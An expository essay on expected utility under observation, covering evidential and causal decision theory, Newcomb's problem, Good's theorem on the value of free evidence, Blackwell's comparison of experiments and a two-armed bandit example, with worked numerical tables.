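# Comparing options by expected utility given one's own observations, and whether an agent can apply the comparison to itself

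## How an agent compares options by expected utility, given what it has observed

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when one cannot be sure what a choice will lead to. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, its *utility*, which measures how strongly the agent prefers it. An option's *expected utility* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), finds the first general statement of this idea in the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advises readers to consider how probable a good or a harm is as well as how large.

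Economists often use expected utility theory to predict behaviour, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, it gets many real choices wrong. Philosophers mostly treat it as a theory of how an agent ought to choose, which wrong predictions do not refute. Disputes about this version begin with the probabilities, which depend on what the agent has observed and may also depend on what the agent is about to do.

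### Acts, states and observations

A walker has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it and leaving it are the *acts*. Rain and no rain are the *states*: ways the world might turn out which, together with the act, settle everything the walker cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the outcomes these utilities:

| | It rains | It stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
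| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

If the walker assigns rain a probability of 0.6, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes the umbrella.

The comparison depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8, the walker would still like being dry and free best and being wet least, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes none of the comparisons.

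An *observation*, written o, is anything the agent has learned before choosing. Suppose the walker looks out of the window at dawn and sees a clear sky, which happens on 90% of dry days and 15% of rainy ones. The walker's probability for rain before looking, 0.6, is the *prior*, and the probability after looking is the *posterior*. The walker gets from one to the other by *conditionalisation*, which replaces each probability P(s) with P(s | o), the probability that s and o are both true divided by the probability of o. The probability of rain and a clear dawn is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, and the probability of a dry day and a clear dawn is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A clear dawn therefore has probability 0.45, and the posterior for rain is 0.09 / 0.45 = 0.2. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, compared with 5 for taking it, so the walker should leave it.

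The quantity the walker has just computed is *conditional expected utility*, the utility an agent expects if it takes act a, having observed o:

E[U | a, o] = Σₛ P(s | a, o) · U(a, s)

The sum runs over the states, and U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that act a has in state s.

Conditioning the probability on the act a makes no difference in the umbrella case, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but it is essential when the act changes how likely the states are. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have had more fun without studying, and that she should therefore not study. She has overlooked that studying makes a pass more likely. Suppose her chance of passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. If she studies,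 a pass has a utility of 1 and a fail −8; if she doesn't, a pass has a utility of 5 and a fail −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of −0.6.

### Two meanings of a change in expected utility

An agent about to decide may want to know how an act changes expected utility. This can mean comparing act a with act b, in which case the change is E[U | a, o] − E[U | b, o]. It can also mean comparing act a with the utility the agent expects now, before deciding.

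What the agent expects now depends on what it thinks it will do. Call the probability it gives to its own performance of an act it is still considering an *act probability*. The present expectation is then the average of the options' scores, weighted by their act probabilities:

E[U | o] = Σₐ P(a | o) · E[U | a, o]

This is an instance of a rule from Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of evidential decision theory. As Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, if A and B exclude each other, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their separate desirabilities, weighted by how likely each is given that one of them is true. The rule applies to an undecided agent because the agent knows that it will do one thing or the other.

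Suppose an agent has two options with expected utilities of 10 and 4. If it thinks it is equally likely to choose either, its present expectation is 7, and deciding on the better option raises that by 3. If it was already certain that it would choose the better option, its expectation was 10, and deciding adds nothing. In both cases, the better option's expected utility is 6 higher than the other's.

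| Probability of choosing the better option | Present expectation | Gain from settling on it | Lead over the other option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

If the agent has probability p of choosing the better option, the gain from deciding on it is 6 × (1 − p). This gain measures how welcome the decision is as news, so it is zero in the last row, where the agent fully expected the decision. The choice still matters there, because the agent would lose 6 by choosing differently. This assumes that the agent can still put a value on an act it is certain not to perform, which is a separate difficulty.

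The two comparisons usually rank the options the same way. Measuring against the present expectation subtracts the same number from every score, so the order doesn't change. The present expectation is an average of the scores, so the best option never scores below it. This assumes that the scores stay the same when the act probabilities change, which is not always true, and that an agent may assign probabilities to its own acts, which the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny.

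### Newcomb's problem

The phrase "given the act" in the formula can be read in two ways. The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the two readings lead to different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this and wants only money, so dollars can stand in for utilities.

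| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

On the evidential reading, the act under consideration counts as evidence about the state of the world, just as a clear dawn is evidence about the weather. An agent who takes one box has thereby learned something about the forecast, and should give a full box probability 0.99. An agent who takes both should give it 0.01. The scores are:

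One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

On the causal reading, an agent scores an act only by what the act would cause, and holds fixed whatever it cannot influence, including whether the box is already full or empty. Let p be the agent's probability that the box is full. Taking one box scores p × $1,000,000, and taking both scores p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both therefore scores $1,000 more at every value of p, however accurate the predictor is. On the evidential reading, accuracy does matter, but the predictor need only be slightly better than chance. Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2018) calculate in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that taking one box scores higher once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

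On *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose using the first reading, which weights the states by P(s | a, o). On *causal decision theory*, it should use the second, which weights a state that the act cannot affect by P(s | o). Joyce shows that both theories are versions of a single conditional expected utility, the utility of an act on the supposition that the agent performs it. They differ in how the act is supposed. The evidential theorist adds the act to the agent's beliefs and sees what follows, while the causal theorist imagines the world as it is with only the act and its effects changed.

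The two measures of change from the previous example give different results here. Suppose the agent thinks itself equally likely to take one box or both. Its present expectation is then $500,500 on both the evidential and the causal scores. Settling on one box raises this expectation by $489,500 on the evidential scores but lowers it by $500 on the causal scores, which are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both when p is a half.

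Evidential and causal decision theory agree about most choices. Arif Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, describes a bet on one of two horses. The bettor is 25% confident in Dunaden and values a win on it at 10, is 75% confident in Red Cadeaux and values a win on that at 8, and values a loss at zero. On both theories, betting on Red Cadeaux has an expected utility of 6 and betting on Dunaden has 2.5, because placing a bet neither affects the race nor tells the bettor anything about it. The two theories assign the same expected utilities when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts and the act and state together determine the outcome.

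### The argument for one box

Jeffrey's theory starts from the fact that people have preferences about things besides their own acts. For example, someone can prefer a sunny tomorrow to a rainy one without having any say in the weather. Jeffrey treats an act as a proposition that differs from others only in that the agent can make it true. As with any proposition, its desirability depends on what the agent would expect if it were true, and the agent should choose the most desirable option. The theory doesn't use the concept of causation, which evidentialists count as an advantage because nobody has a settled account of what causation is. Evidentialists can also ask causal decision theorists why a rational agent would sometimes pass over a more desirable act for a less desirable one. Causal decision theorists have to hold this because, as Schwarz shows in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*,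 an act's evidential score equals its desirability in Jeffrey's sense.

Ahmed defends this view today. He advises agents to consider what a decision reveals, not what it causes. In his earlier book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), he accepts that causal relations exist but denies that beliefs about them have any special role in choice. Much of his case consists of examples in which people who give those beliefs a special role end up with less money. Newcomb's problem is already such an example, because people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand, and everyone can see this in advance.

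### The argument for two boxes

The causal reply goes back to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in May 1972. In *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), Stalnaker argues that deliberation compares what will happen if I do this with what would happen if I did something else. An act can be a sign of a good state without contributing to it, and someone who performs the act because it is such a sign changes the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same. He adds that someone who has taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem should bet against finding the million. That is no cause for regret, because the other choice would have changed the fair odds without changing what was in the box.

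Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned this into a theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981). In their theory, a rational agent evaluates an act by weighting each outcome by the probability that it would happen if the agent performed the act. Their formula needs a definite fact about what would happen, and J. Dmitri Gallow shows how it fails without one in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose a bet on a coin toss costs $100 and pays $1 if won. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" both get probability zero, so the formula gives the bet a value of zero and ranks it no worse than declining. Lewis's version avoids this problem. The agent lists the hypotheses about how the things it cares about, including their chances, depend on its acts, then averages the act's value over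 those hypotheses using their present probabilities. The versions agree in Newcomb's problem.

Lewis also made the best-known charge against noncausal decision theory, which he accuses in *Causal decision theory* (1988) of commending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Joyce makes the same complaint by playing a trick on his readers. He tells them that a gene makes its carriers gullible, and that everyone who turns to page 3 of his book has it. Turning the page is therefore bad news, but it does no harm, and the book is fun. Closing the book on page 2 would not remove the gene, so Joyce thinks it irrational to give up the pleasure of reading on. He accepts that all value is a kind of news value, but holds that only some kinds of news are relevant to deciding what to do.

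For Newcomb's problem, the most persuasive argument for taking both boxes may be one in Schwarz's textbook. In it, a friend who wants the agent to do well has seen inside the opaque box. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent knows what the advice would be without hearing it. Expected utility is meant to guide people who do not know which option is best in light of all the facts, but on the causal view, the agent here does know.

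### Why the dispute has not ended

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis responds to the one-boxers' taunt: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? He answers that he never had the chance, because the predictor had reserved the million for the irrational before the two-boxer came to choose. But he concedes that one-boxers can consistently reject this answer, and he calls the dispute a standoff. To see why, suppose a predictor rewards whichever choice is irrational by evidential standards. Once the predictor convincingly announces this policy, that choice becomes strong evidence of a million, which makes it rational by evidential standards and contradicts the supposition. So an evidentialist can never knowingly face a problem that rewards what evidentialists consider irrational, while a causalist faces the causal equivalent in Newcomb's problem.

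Causalists have looked for a better test of rationality than how much wealth an agent ends up with. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer conclude that the mark of a rational agent is how much wealth it creates over the long run. That fits the two-boxer's view that taking both boxes always creates $1,000 and taking one creates nothing, but an evidentialist has no reason to accept that view.

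People tend to lean the other way in a second case. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent deciding whether to pet a kitten, in a world with a parasite that makes its hosts attracted to cats. Petting the kitten is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Half of all agents are infected, and 80% of infected agents pet the kitten, compared with 20% of healthy ones. Petting is therefore evidence of infection, so its evidential expected utility is −7, compared with −2 for not petting. Its causal expected utility is −4, compared with −5 for not petting, because petting doesn't cause infection. The researchers propose judging a theory by whether its followers win. They conclude that followers of evidential theory lose here, that followers of causal theory lose in Newcomb's problem, and that neither theory can be the final answer.

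That conclusion seems to depend on using different standards in the two cases. In Newcomb's problem, the paper counts one-boxers as winners because they end up richer. Agents who leave the kitten alone also end up better off on average, at −2 compared with −7 for those who pet it, but the paper counts petting as the winning move because it adds 1 whatever the agent's health. If the paper used the same standard in both cases, one theory would win both, and which theory won would depend on the standard. The appeal to winning doesn't settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about what an agent should compare its winnings with.

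Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured taking two boxes, 21.3% favoured taking one, and nearly half picked neither. Some causalists concede much to one-boxers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a compromise in which a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition can still influence the prediction, even though taking one box when the choice comes is irrational.

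### Choices in sequence

That compromise already involves more than one decision, and the formula for a single choice has to grow to cover such cases. Let an agent act, observe, act again, and so on for a fixed number of steps. Write h for everything it has done and seen so far and e for what it observes next. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. If the agent follows a given policy, the value of its next act a is

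V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

where u(e) is the utility that arrives with e, and the last term is the value of continuing with the policy from there. The agent conditionalises as it goes along. Even a causal decision theorist treats past acts as evidence, and the disagreement concerns only acts still to come.

Everitt and colleagues found that the evidential rule extends to this setting in two natural ways. When the agent works out the probability of its next observation, it can condition on its next act alone ("what I do next") or on the whole policy it means to follow from now on ("the kind of agent I am"). Suppose the agent may look inside Newcomb's opaque box before choosing, and is evaluating the plan of looking and then taking one box whatever it sees. An agent that conditions on its next act alone gives a full box probability one half, because looking is no evidence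 about the forecast, so it values the plan at $500,000. An agent that conditions on its policy values the plan at $990,000, because being the kind of agent who would take one box regardless is excellent evidence about the forecast. Neither agent would carry out the plan, because once it had seen the contents, taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more on any theory. The definitions allow only plans that the agent would still want to follow when the time came.

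The causal rule has only one extension. A causal agent imagines setting its later acts by hand, and an act set by hand is no evidence about anything earlier. Its prediction of the next observation is therefore the same whether it sets one act or all of them. A causal agent will, however, pay to influence a forecast that hasn't been made yet. In another of the paper's examples, the agent can sign a contract before the predictor makes the forecast. The contract costs $300,000 and fines the signer $2,000 for taking both boxes. The causal agent signs and then takes one box, which yields $700,000, compared with the $501,000 it expects from refusing to sign and taking both. An evidential agent of either kind refuses to sign, takes one box anyway, and expects $990,000.

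All of these agents have beliefs about what they will do, and for technical reasons Everitt and colleagues require them to give every available act a probability above zero. But none of the agents has a model of itself as part of the world. The paper ends by discussing this gap, which it illustrates with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. If an agent plays against a copy of its own program, the copy betrays exactly when the agent does. The choices match because the same computation produces both, not because one causes the other, and the causal diagrams behind the formula can't represent that kind of link.

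The walker with the umbrella was unsure only about the weather. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about is also unsure what it will choose, what it will come to believe, and where its reasoning will lead. Can it still score its options one by one and take the best, despite this uncertainty about itself?

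## A free tip before a bet: when evidence makes an option look worse

The effect of new evidence on an option's expected utility is easiest to see when an agent is unsure about the world but not about itself. A bettor can stake $1 on a horse at even odds, so she gains $1 if it wins and loses $1 if it doesn't. She gives the horse a 0.6 chance of winning. The expected utility of betting is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.20, and that of not betting is 0, so she should bet.

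Before she bets, a tipster offers her a free forecast. If the horse is going to win, he forecasts a loss with probability 0.2, and if it is going to lose, he forecasts a loss with probability 0.7. She will therefore hear a forecast of a loss with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. That forecast would lower her probability of a win to 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3 and make the bet worth −0.40. A forecast of a win would raise her probability to 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8 and make the bet worth 0.60. Arif Ahmed and Bernhard Salow analyse a bet of this kind in *Don't Look Now*, leaving the tipster's reliability open.

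### What makes a score fall

The forecast of a loss took 0.60 off the value of the bet. To see where a change like this comes from, write conditionalisation in the form known as Bayes' theorem:

P(s | a, o) = P(s | a) · P(o | s, a) / P(o | a)

The fraction P(o | s, a) / P(o | a) is a *likelihood ratio*. It compares how likely the observation is in state s with how likely it is overall. Call it L(s). States with a ratio above 1 gain probability, and states with a ratio below 1 lose it. If utility depends only on the act and the state, the option's new score is

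E[U | a, o] = Σₛ P(s | a) · L(s) · U(a, s)

The new score is therefore the average of L(s) × U(a, s), using the old probabilities. Under those same probabilities, L(s) has an average of 1, because the new probabilities have to add up to 1. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

E[U | a, o] − E[U | a] = Cov(U(a, s), L(s))

A covariance is negative when one quantity tends to be high where the other is low. An option therefore looks worse exactly when the observation is relatively more likely in the states where the option does badly. Here is the calculation for the forecast of a loss:

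| | Prior probability | Utility of the bet | Likelihood ratio | Utility × ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The horse wins | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The horse loses | 0.4 | −1 | 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 | −1.75 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 1 | −0.40 |

The covariance is −0.40 − 0.20 × 1 = −0.60, which matches the fall from 0.20 to −0.40.

With only two states, the covariance is the product of three factors: the two prior probabilities multiplied together, the gap between the utilities, and the gap between the likelihood ratios. Here that is 0.24 × 2 × (−1.25) = −0.60. If any factor is zero, the observation doesn't change the option's score. This happens when the option does equally well in both states, as not betting does, when the observation is equally likely in both states, or when the agent was already certain of the state.

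With three or more states, the same observation can be bad news for one agent and good news for another. Suppose the horse might also tie for first, which would return the bettor's stake. A rumour from the stables has probability 0.3 if the horse will win, 0.1 if it will tie and 0.2 if it will lose. After hearing the rumour, a bettor who has ruled out a tie should value the bet more, while a bettor who has ruled out a win should value it less.

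In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) worked out which observations are bad news whatever the agent believed beforehand. They are the ones that become steadily less likely as the state gets better. One of his applications is a sealed-bid auction, where winning is bad news about the prize's value. A bidder is more likely to win when rivals bid low, and rivals are more likely to bid low when the prize is worth little. Winning with a low bid is worse news, because every rival bid even lower.

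### When the best option changes

A fall in an option's score is no reason to abandon it unless another option overtakes it. Suppose option a is ahead of option b before the observation. Then b overtakes a exactly when a's score falls, relative to b's, by more than a's lead. If neither act affects the states or the observation, or is evidence about them, the condition for a reversal is

Cov(U(a, s) − U(b, s), L(s)) < −(E[U | a] − E[U | b])

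Before the forecast, betting had an expected utility of 0.20, and not betting had 0. The forecast of a loss lowers the expected utility of betting by 0.60, to −0.40, and doesn't change that of not betting, so the bettor should keep her dollar.

A less reliable tipster would not have changed the bettor's mind. Suppose he forecasts a loss with probability 0.4 if the horse will win and 0.5 if it will lose. After that forecast, her probability of a win is 0.24 / 0.44, or about 0.55, and the bet is worth about 0.09, which is less than before but still better than not betting. Since she started with odds of 3 to 2 on a win, a forecast of a loss should stop her only if it is more than 1.5 times as likely before a loss as before a win. For the original tipster, this ratio is 3.5.

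An option can also remain the best one when evidence lowers its value, if the evidence lowers the value of the alternatives too. Suppose the bettor has promised to back the horse with one of two bookmakers, and the second pays only 90 cents for a win. The forecast of a loss lowers the value of the second bookmaker's bet from 0.14 to −0.43. The first bookmaker's bet is still better, at −0.40, though she would now prefer not to bet at all.

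News that improves every option can change the choice too, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Giacomo Bonanno (1988), in *Can Good News Lead to a More Pessimistic Choice of Action?*, describes a seller who must name a price without knowing the most that the buyer would pay. At first, the best price is 50 cents. The seller then receives a signal that makes a higher limit more likely. The following figures come from Bonanno's probabilities:

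| Price | Chance of a sale before the signal | Expected revenue | Chance of a sale after the signal | Expected revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 cents | 10% | 5 cents | 16.7% | 8.3 cents |
| 25 cents | 15% | 3.75 cents | 50% | 12.5 cents |

The signal makes both prices look better to the seller, but it lowers the best price to 25 cents. This is because the signal is most likely when the buyer's limit is moderate, and a moderate limit favours the lower price. A buyer with this signal would gain by showing it to the seller, even though it is evidence that the buyer is willing to pay more. Bonanno proves that good news about the buyer's limit can't lower the seller's best price if the signal never becomes less likely as the limit rises.

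### Why an agent cannot expect bad news

The bettor knows that the forecast will change the value of the bet, but she can't say in advance which way. Weighting the two possible scores by the probability of each forecast gives

0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × (−0.40) = 0.20

which is what the bet was worth to begin with. The same is true of any option that the agent holds fixed. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* derives this in a few lines, and the main step is easy to follow. After an observation o, the probability of a state is P(s) · P(o | s) / P(o). To average over the possible observations, multiply by P(o) and add up the results. P(o) cancels, which leaves P(s) multiplied by the sum of P(o | s) over all the observations. That sum is 1, so each state's probability averages back to its prior. A fixed option's expected utility is a weighted sum of those probabilities, so it averages back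 too.

An agent that conditionalises therefore cannot expect its estimate of a fixed option's value to fall. If the bettor expected the forecast to make the bet look worse on average, she would already be valuing it too highly by her own standards.

She can still think a fall is more likely than a rise. A lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of paying $1,000,000 is worth $1 before the draw, yet its owner can be almost certain that the draw will make it worthless. The tiny chance of a huge rise balances the near certainty of a small fall. For the bettor, the rise is more likely but smaller, with a 0.6 probability of a rise of 0.40 and a 0.4 probability of a fall of 0.60.

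### Good's theorem

The bettor doesn't have to hold her choice fixed. She can listen first and then do whatever looks best, which makes the forecast worth something to her. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, set out the comparison in a table like this one:

| | Forecast of a win (probability 0.6) | Forecast of a loss (probability 0.4) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
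| Bet | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best option after each forecast | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

If she decides now, she picks the row with the higher average and expects 0.20. If she listens first, she picks the higher entry in each column and expects 0.36.

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that listening can never come out worse in such a comparison. His theorem is that, for an agent choosing among a set of acts,

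Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[U | a, o] ≥ maxₐ Σₒ P(o) · E[U | a, o]

The left side, an average of maxima, is the expected utility of observing first and then choosing. The right side, a maximum of averages, is the expected utility of choosing now, because each act's possible scores average back to its present score. The left side is at least as large as the right.

To prove it, let a* be the act that looks best before the observation. Whatever the agent then observes, a* is still available, so the best act after that observation scores at least as high as a* does. Averaging the best act's score over the possible observations, weighted by their probabilities, gives the value of observing first. Averaging a*'s score in the same way gives its present score, so observing first is at least as good as choosing a* now. The two are equal only if a* is still best, or tied for best, after every observation with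 positive probability. That is why the less reliable tipster's tip is worth nothing to the bettor, who would bet whatever the tipster said.

Good's theorem concerns what the agent should expect before it looks. After a forecast of a loss, the bettor's best option is worth 0, less than the 0.20 she began with. The forecast may also mislead her, as Ahmed and Salow point out. With probability 0.12, it leads her to decline a bet that would have won, and with probability 0.28, it leads her to decline one that would have lost. Each case involves $1, so her expected gain from the forecast is 0.28 − 0.12 = 0.16, which is the difference between 0.36 and 0.20. The lecture notes in SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022) treat this difference as the most that an agent should pay for the evidence, which for the bettor is 16 cents.

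The theorem can also be shown geometrically, on a graph of the value of the bettor's best option against her probability of a win. The graph is flat at 0 until the probability reaches 0.5, because below that she does best not to bet. It then rises in a straight line to 1. The forecast will move her probability from 0.6 to either 0.3 or 0.8. A straight line joining the points on the graph at 0.3 and 0.8 has a height of 0.36 at 0.6, while the graph has a height of 0.20. A graph is *convex* if no line joining two of its points goes below it. The value of the best option is always convex, because it is the highest of several straight lines, one for each act. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) uses this fact to show that information never has a negative value.

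Frank Ramsey drew nearly the same diagram in the 1920s in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published only after his death (Ramsey 1990). He considers an agent who can adjust an act by small degrees, as a bettor might adjust the size of a stake. The graph then curves everywhere, so any relevant evidence has positive value. The bettor's all-or-nothing choice instead gives a graph with a single bend, and the less reliable tipster's forecasts only move her along the straight part.

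### The question Good was answering

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the problem behind Good's note. In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. He was criticizing the view that probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence. On that view, a horse's probability of winning given only its jockey's name is just as correct as its probability given everything known about the race. John Maynard Keynes had already called a version of the question "highly perplexing" in 1921. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson answered it in 1931 with an argument about repeated bets, and L. J. Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

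Good argued that an agent who wants to maximise expected utility has a reason to gather more evidence if it is free. He thought this also justified using all the evidence one already has, because consulting one's own records is another free observation. Bradley and Steele object that this confuses a rule about seeking evidence with a rule about basing beliefs on the evidence in hand. The objection seems right, because Good's proof assumes that the agent conditionalises on whatever it learns, so it can't also give the agent a reason to do so.

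### What the proof assumes

Good's proof is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out several that Good left unstated, and later writers have added others. Together they come to this:

- The observation is free. It costs no money, time or opportunity, and knowing the answer doesn't change how good any outcome is. Evidence that comes only from trying an option is not free in this sense.
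- Observing doesn't change the states or the options. Skyrms illustrates the danger with a film in which Costello, asked to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure.
- The states don't depend on which act the agent chooses. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this condition under the name *act-state independence*.
- The possible observations form a *partition*: exactly one of them is true, and the agent learns which one and nothing more.
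- The agent is certain that it will conditionalise on what it learns and then choose the act with the highest new score.
- The agent has one definite probability for each state, not a range of them. If there are infinitely many states, its probabilities must also obey the usual rule for adding up infinite sums.

These conditions are easy to meet at a racecourse but can fail elsewhere, for example when an agent can't tell exactly what it has learned. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz also finds a gap in the reasoning. Good calculates the value of observing by averaging over the possible observations, weighted by the agent's present probabilities. But decision theory should evaluate observing like any other act, on the supposition that the agent does it. The two methods agree for the bettor, because the act of asking for a tip neither affects the race nor tells her anything about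 it.

Philosophers have weakened the premise about conditionalisation. Suppose the bettor hears the tipster over a bad telephone line and is only 90% sure that he forecast a loss. She can't conditionalise on the forecast, because she isn't certain what it was. Under Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, she takes a weighted average of the probabilities she would give a win after each possible forecast, which is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. Paul Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that Good's theorem still holds for agents who follow this rule.

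Skyrms goes further and drops any description of what the agent learns. The agent need only trust its future beliefs, meaning that its present probability for a claim, given that its future probability for that claim will be x, is also x. Its expected future probabilities then equal its present ones, so the convexity argument still applies. The learning could consist only of sitting and thinking.

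### Comparing one tip with another

Good's theorem compares hearing a tip with hearing nothing. The statistician David Blackwell had already studied the wider question of when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every agent and every decision. Blackwell calls a source an *experiment* and describes it by the probability of each possible result in each state; the tipster is an experiment with two results.

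*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one experiment *more informative* than another if, in every decision problem, an agent using the first can match the expected losses of any strategy based on the second, in every state. The first is *sufficient* for the second if someone could reproduce the second's results by randomly scrambling the first's, in a way that doesn't depend on the state. Economists now call this scrambling *garbling*.

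Suppose the bettor hears the tipster's forecasts only through a friend, who reverses one in four at random. The friend's report is then a garbling of the tipster's forecast. The friend reports a loss with probability 0.35 if the horse will win and 0.60 if it will lose. Listening to the friend is worth 0.23 to the bettor, compared with 0.36 for the tipster. No change in the stakes could make the friend the better source, because anyone who hears the tipster can also reverse one forecast in four at random, and can therefore do anything the friend's listeners can do.

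This argument shows that a sufficient experiment is always more informative. The converse is harder to prove. It states that if one experiment is at least as good as another in every decision problem, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved this for two states in 1951. Sherman and Stein extended the result to any experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

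*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Tilman Börgers, 2023) proves that these conditions are also equivalent to the better experiment spreading the agent's possible posteriors further apart around the same average. The tipster moves the bettor's probability to 0.3 or 0.8, while the friend moves it only to about 0.47 or 0.71. Good's theorem follows as a special case. Anyone can garble an experiment into silence by replacing every forecast with the same blank message, so no experiment can be worse than hearing nothing.

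Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. Suppose a cautious tipster forecasts a loss for 40% of the horses that will lose and for none of those that will win. The table gives the expected utility of listening to each source and then choosing whether to bet, with the bettor's prior still at 0.6.

| Stakes | No tip | Friend | Original tipster | Cautious tipster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
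| Win $1 or lose $1 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Win $3 or lose $1 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.56 |
| Win $1 or lose $3 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

At even odds, the bettor has no reason to prefer either tipster. If a win pays $3, she should turn down the bet only when a loss is very likely, and only the cautious tipster can convince her of that. If a loss costs $3, she needs to be more than 75% sure of a win before betting. The original tipster's forecast of a win makes her 80% sure, but the cautious tipster's makes her only about 71% sure.

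## Two slot machines: when bad luck ends the learning

The bettor heard the tipster's forecast whether or not she bet, but many agents can learn an option's payoff only by choosing it. Suppose a gambler plays one of two slot machines each round. The steady machine pays 0.45 every time. The unknown machine pays either 1 or nothing, and before playing it the gambler considers every payout probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after the "one-armed bandits" in casinos.

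With that prior, a gambler who has seen s wins in n plays of the unknown machine should expect (s + 1) / (n + 2) from the next play. That is 0.5 at the start and 1/3 after one loss. A *greedy* gambler, who always takes the option with the highest expected next payoff, therefore starts with the unknown machine. If she loses that first play, she moves to the steady machine and never comes back. The steady machine pays the 0.45 she expected every round, and she learns nothing more about the unknown machine, so her estimate of it stays at 1/3.

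Suppose the unknown machine's true chance is 0.8. The gambler then loses her first play 20% of the time, and when she does, she abandons the machine and gives up an average of 0.35 in every later round. She can also abandon it after an early win, because a win followed by two losses lowers her estimate to 0.4. Counting all such later runs of bad luck, the chance that she abandons the better machine is just under 25%.

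She updated correctly. A loss is more likely on a poor machine than on a good one, so by the covariance condition it should lower her estimate. More plays would probably have corrected that estimate, but she has stopped playing. Good's theorem doesn't apply because this evidence is not free.

### What another try is worth

After one loss, another play of the unknown machine costs the gambler 0.45 − 1/3, or about 0.117, in expected payoff. With probability 1/3 she wins, which raises her estimate to 0.5, and the machine is then worth 0.05 more per round than the steady one. With probability 2/3 she loses again, and returns to the steady machine. If she commits herself to the better-looking machine after this one try, and N rounds follow it, her expected gain is

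(1/3) × 0.05 × N − 0.117

This is zero when N is 7, so the try pays only if more than seven rounds follow it.

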